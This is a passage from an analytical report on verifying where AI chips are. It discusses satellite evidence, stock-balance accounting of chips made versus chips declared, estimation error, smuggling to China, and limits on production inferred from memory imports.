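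A later satellite image could help check whether the plans for Yiwu were carried out. The site's share of the chips would be about 80,500, which would need roughly 80 to 100 megawatts. Running them would require a large substation and rows of cooling equipment. If the image showed both, an analyst would still need another document, such as a loan filing with serial numbers, to tell whether the chips were made by Nvidia or Huawei.

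Even a document that names American hardware may not refer to products that US export controls cover. In a May report on Xinjiang, C4ADS (2026) describes a 2024 contract for a system that tracks students at a vocational school. The contract specified American processors and graphics cards, but these were too weak to fall under the controls.

### Why a missing 400,000 chips may not be missing

Trade data could also support a stock balance, which compares the number of chips that should exist with the number that states declare. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they compare the uranium that enters and leaves a plant with what they find inside. For one country, the calculation is:

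undeclared chips = chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped − chips declared

Comparing the number of chips made with the number declared is simplest for the whole world, because imports and exports cancel out. Suppose companies have made 10 million AI chips, none have been scrapped, and all states together declare 9.6 million. The gap is 400,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden data centers with 20,000 chips each. But if analysts know the number made only to within 5 percent, it could be anywhere from 9.5 million to 10.5 million, and anywhere from zero to 900,000 chips could be missing.

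A 5 percent error is easy to make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates mainly on company earnings, analysts' figures and media reports. If chipmakers earned $300 billion from AI chips at an average price of $30,000, they sold 10 million. If the average price was $28,500, they sold about 10.5 million, and the difference of about 500,000 chips is larger than the gap in the example.

In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category of other owners. This spreadsheet error had inflated its estimate of the world's total AI compute by the equivalent of around 1 million H100s, or about 5 percent (Epoch AI, 2026). That is as much as 50 hidden data centers with 20,000 H100s each. Epoch AI published the correction, which a government might not do with a secret estimate.

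Better data would quickly make the balance more useful. If analysts knew the total to within 1 percent, they could conclude that between 300,000 and 500,000 chips were missing, and states would owe an explanation. To detect a single hidden building with 20,000 chips, they would have to know the total to within 0.2 percent, and public sales figures are unlikely ever to be that precise.

Combining estimates for several manufacturers reduces the percentage uncertainty only if the errors are independent. Suppose four companies each made 2.5 million chips, and analysts know each number to within 10 percent, or 250,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty in the total would be about 500,000 chips. If analysts had made the same wrong assumption about prices for all four companies, the errors would add up to 1 million.

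Manufacturers already know how many chips they have shipped. If an agreement required them to give inspectors the serial numbers, inspectors could compare those with a state's declaration to see which chips were missing from it and who first bought them. Independent analysts probably wouldn't see the manufacturers' full lists, because the lists would reveal what each customer owned. But analysts could report serial numbers they found in loan documents or resale listings, as Bloomberg did, and inspectors could check whether a state had declared those chips.

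CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes better records of new chips after they leave the factory. The US government would certify distributors, require approved shipping companies and use digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper ones. These measures would do little to track chips that smugglers have already moved. Someone would also have to track broken chips. If a state said that it had scrapped 3 percent of 10 million chips, that would explain 300,000 of the missing 400,000, so inspectors would want to see the remains.

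A balance for China alone would be even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into the country, and its median estimate is about a third of China's total compute. China might also hesitate to declare smuggled chips even if it had no plan to cheat, because the declaration would give the United States evidence against the companies that supplied them. An agreement could prevent some false declarations by guaranteeing that nobody would use the declared information for prosecutions.

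### Chips that never cross a border

Wasil and colleagues say a country could evade an analysis of customs data by making chips domestically or using older ones. No country's foreign trade statistics include a chip that Huawei makes in China and sells to a Chinese data center, or one that a company imported years before anyone was monitoring chip imports.

Domestic chips are still a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but even a share that small can matter in a stock balance. If Nvidia's output in a year were equivalent to 10 million H100s, 4 percent would be 400,000, which is the entire gap in the example.

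Analysts can roughly estimate a country's chip production from the parts it has to import. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how to estimate the amount of high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, which comes in stacks. Suppose each Chinese chip needs eight stacks, and China has imported 8 million. Chinese companies could have made at most 1 million chips with them, and fewer if some chips failed in production. This limit would hold only if China imported all its high-bandwidth memory. If Chinese factories supplied another 4 million stacks, the limit would rise to 1.5 million chips without any change in the import records.
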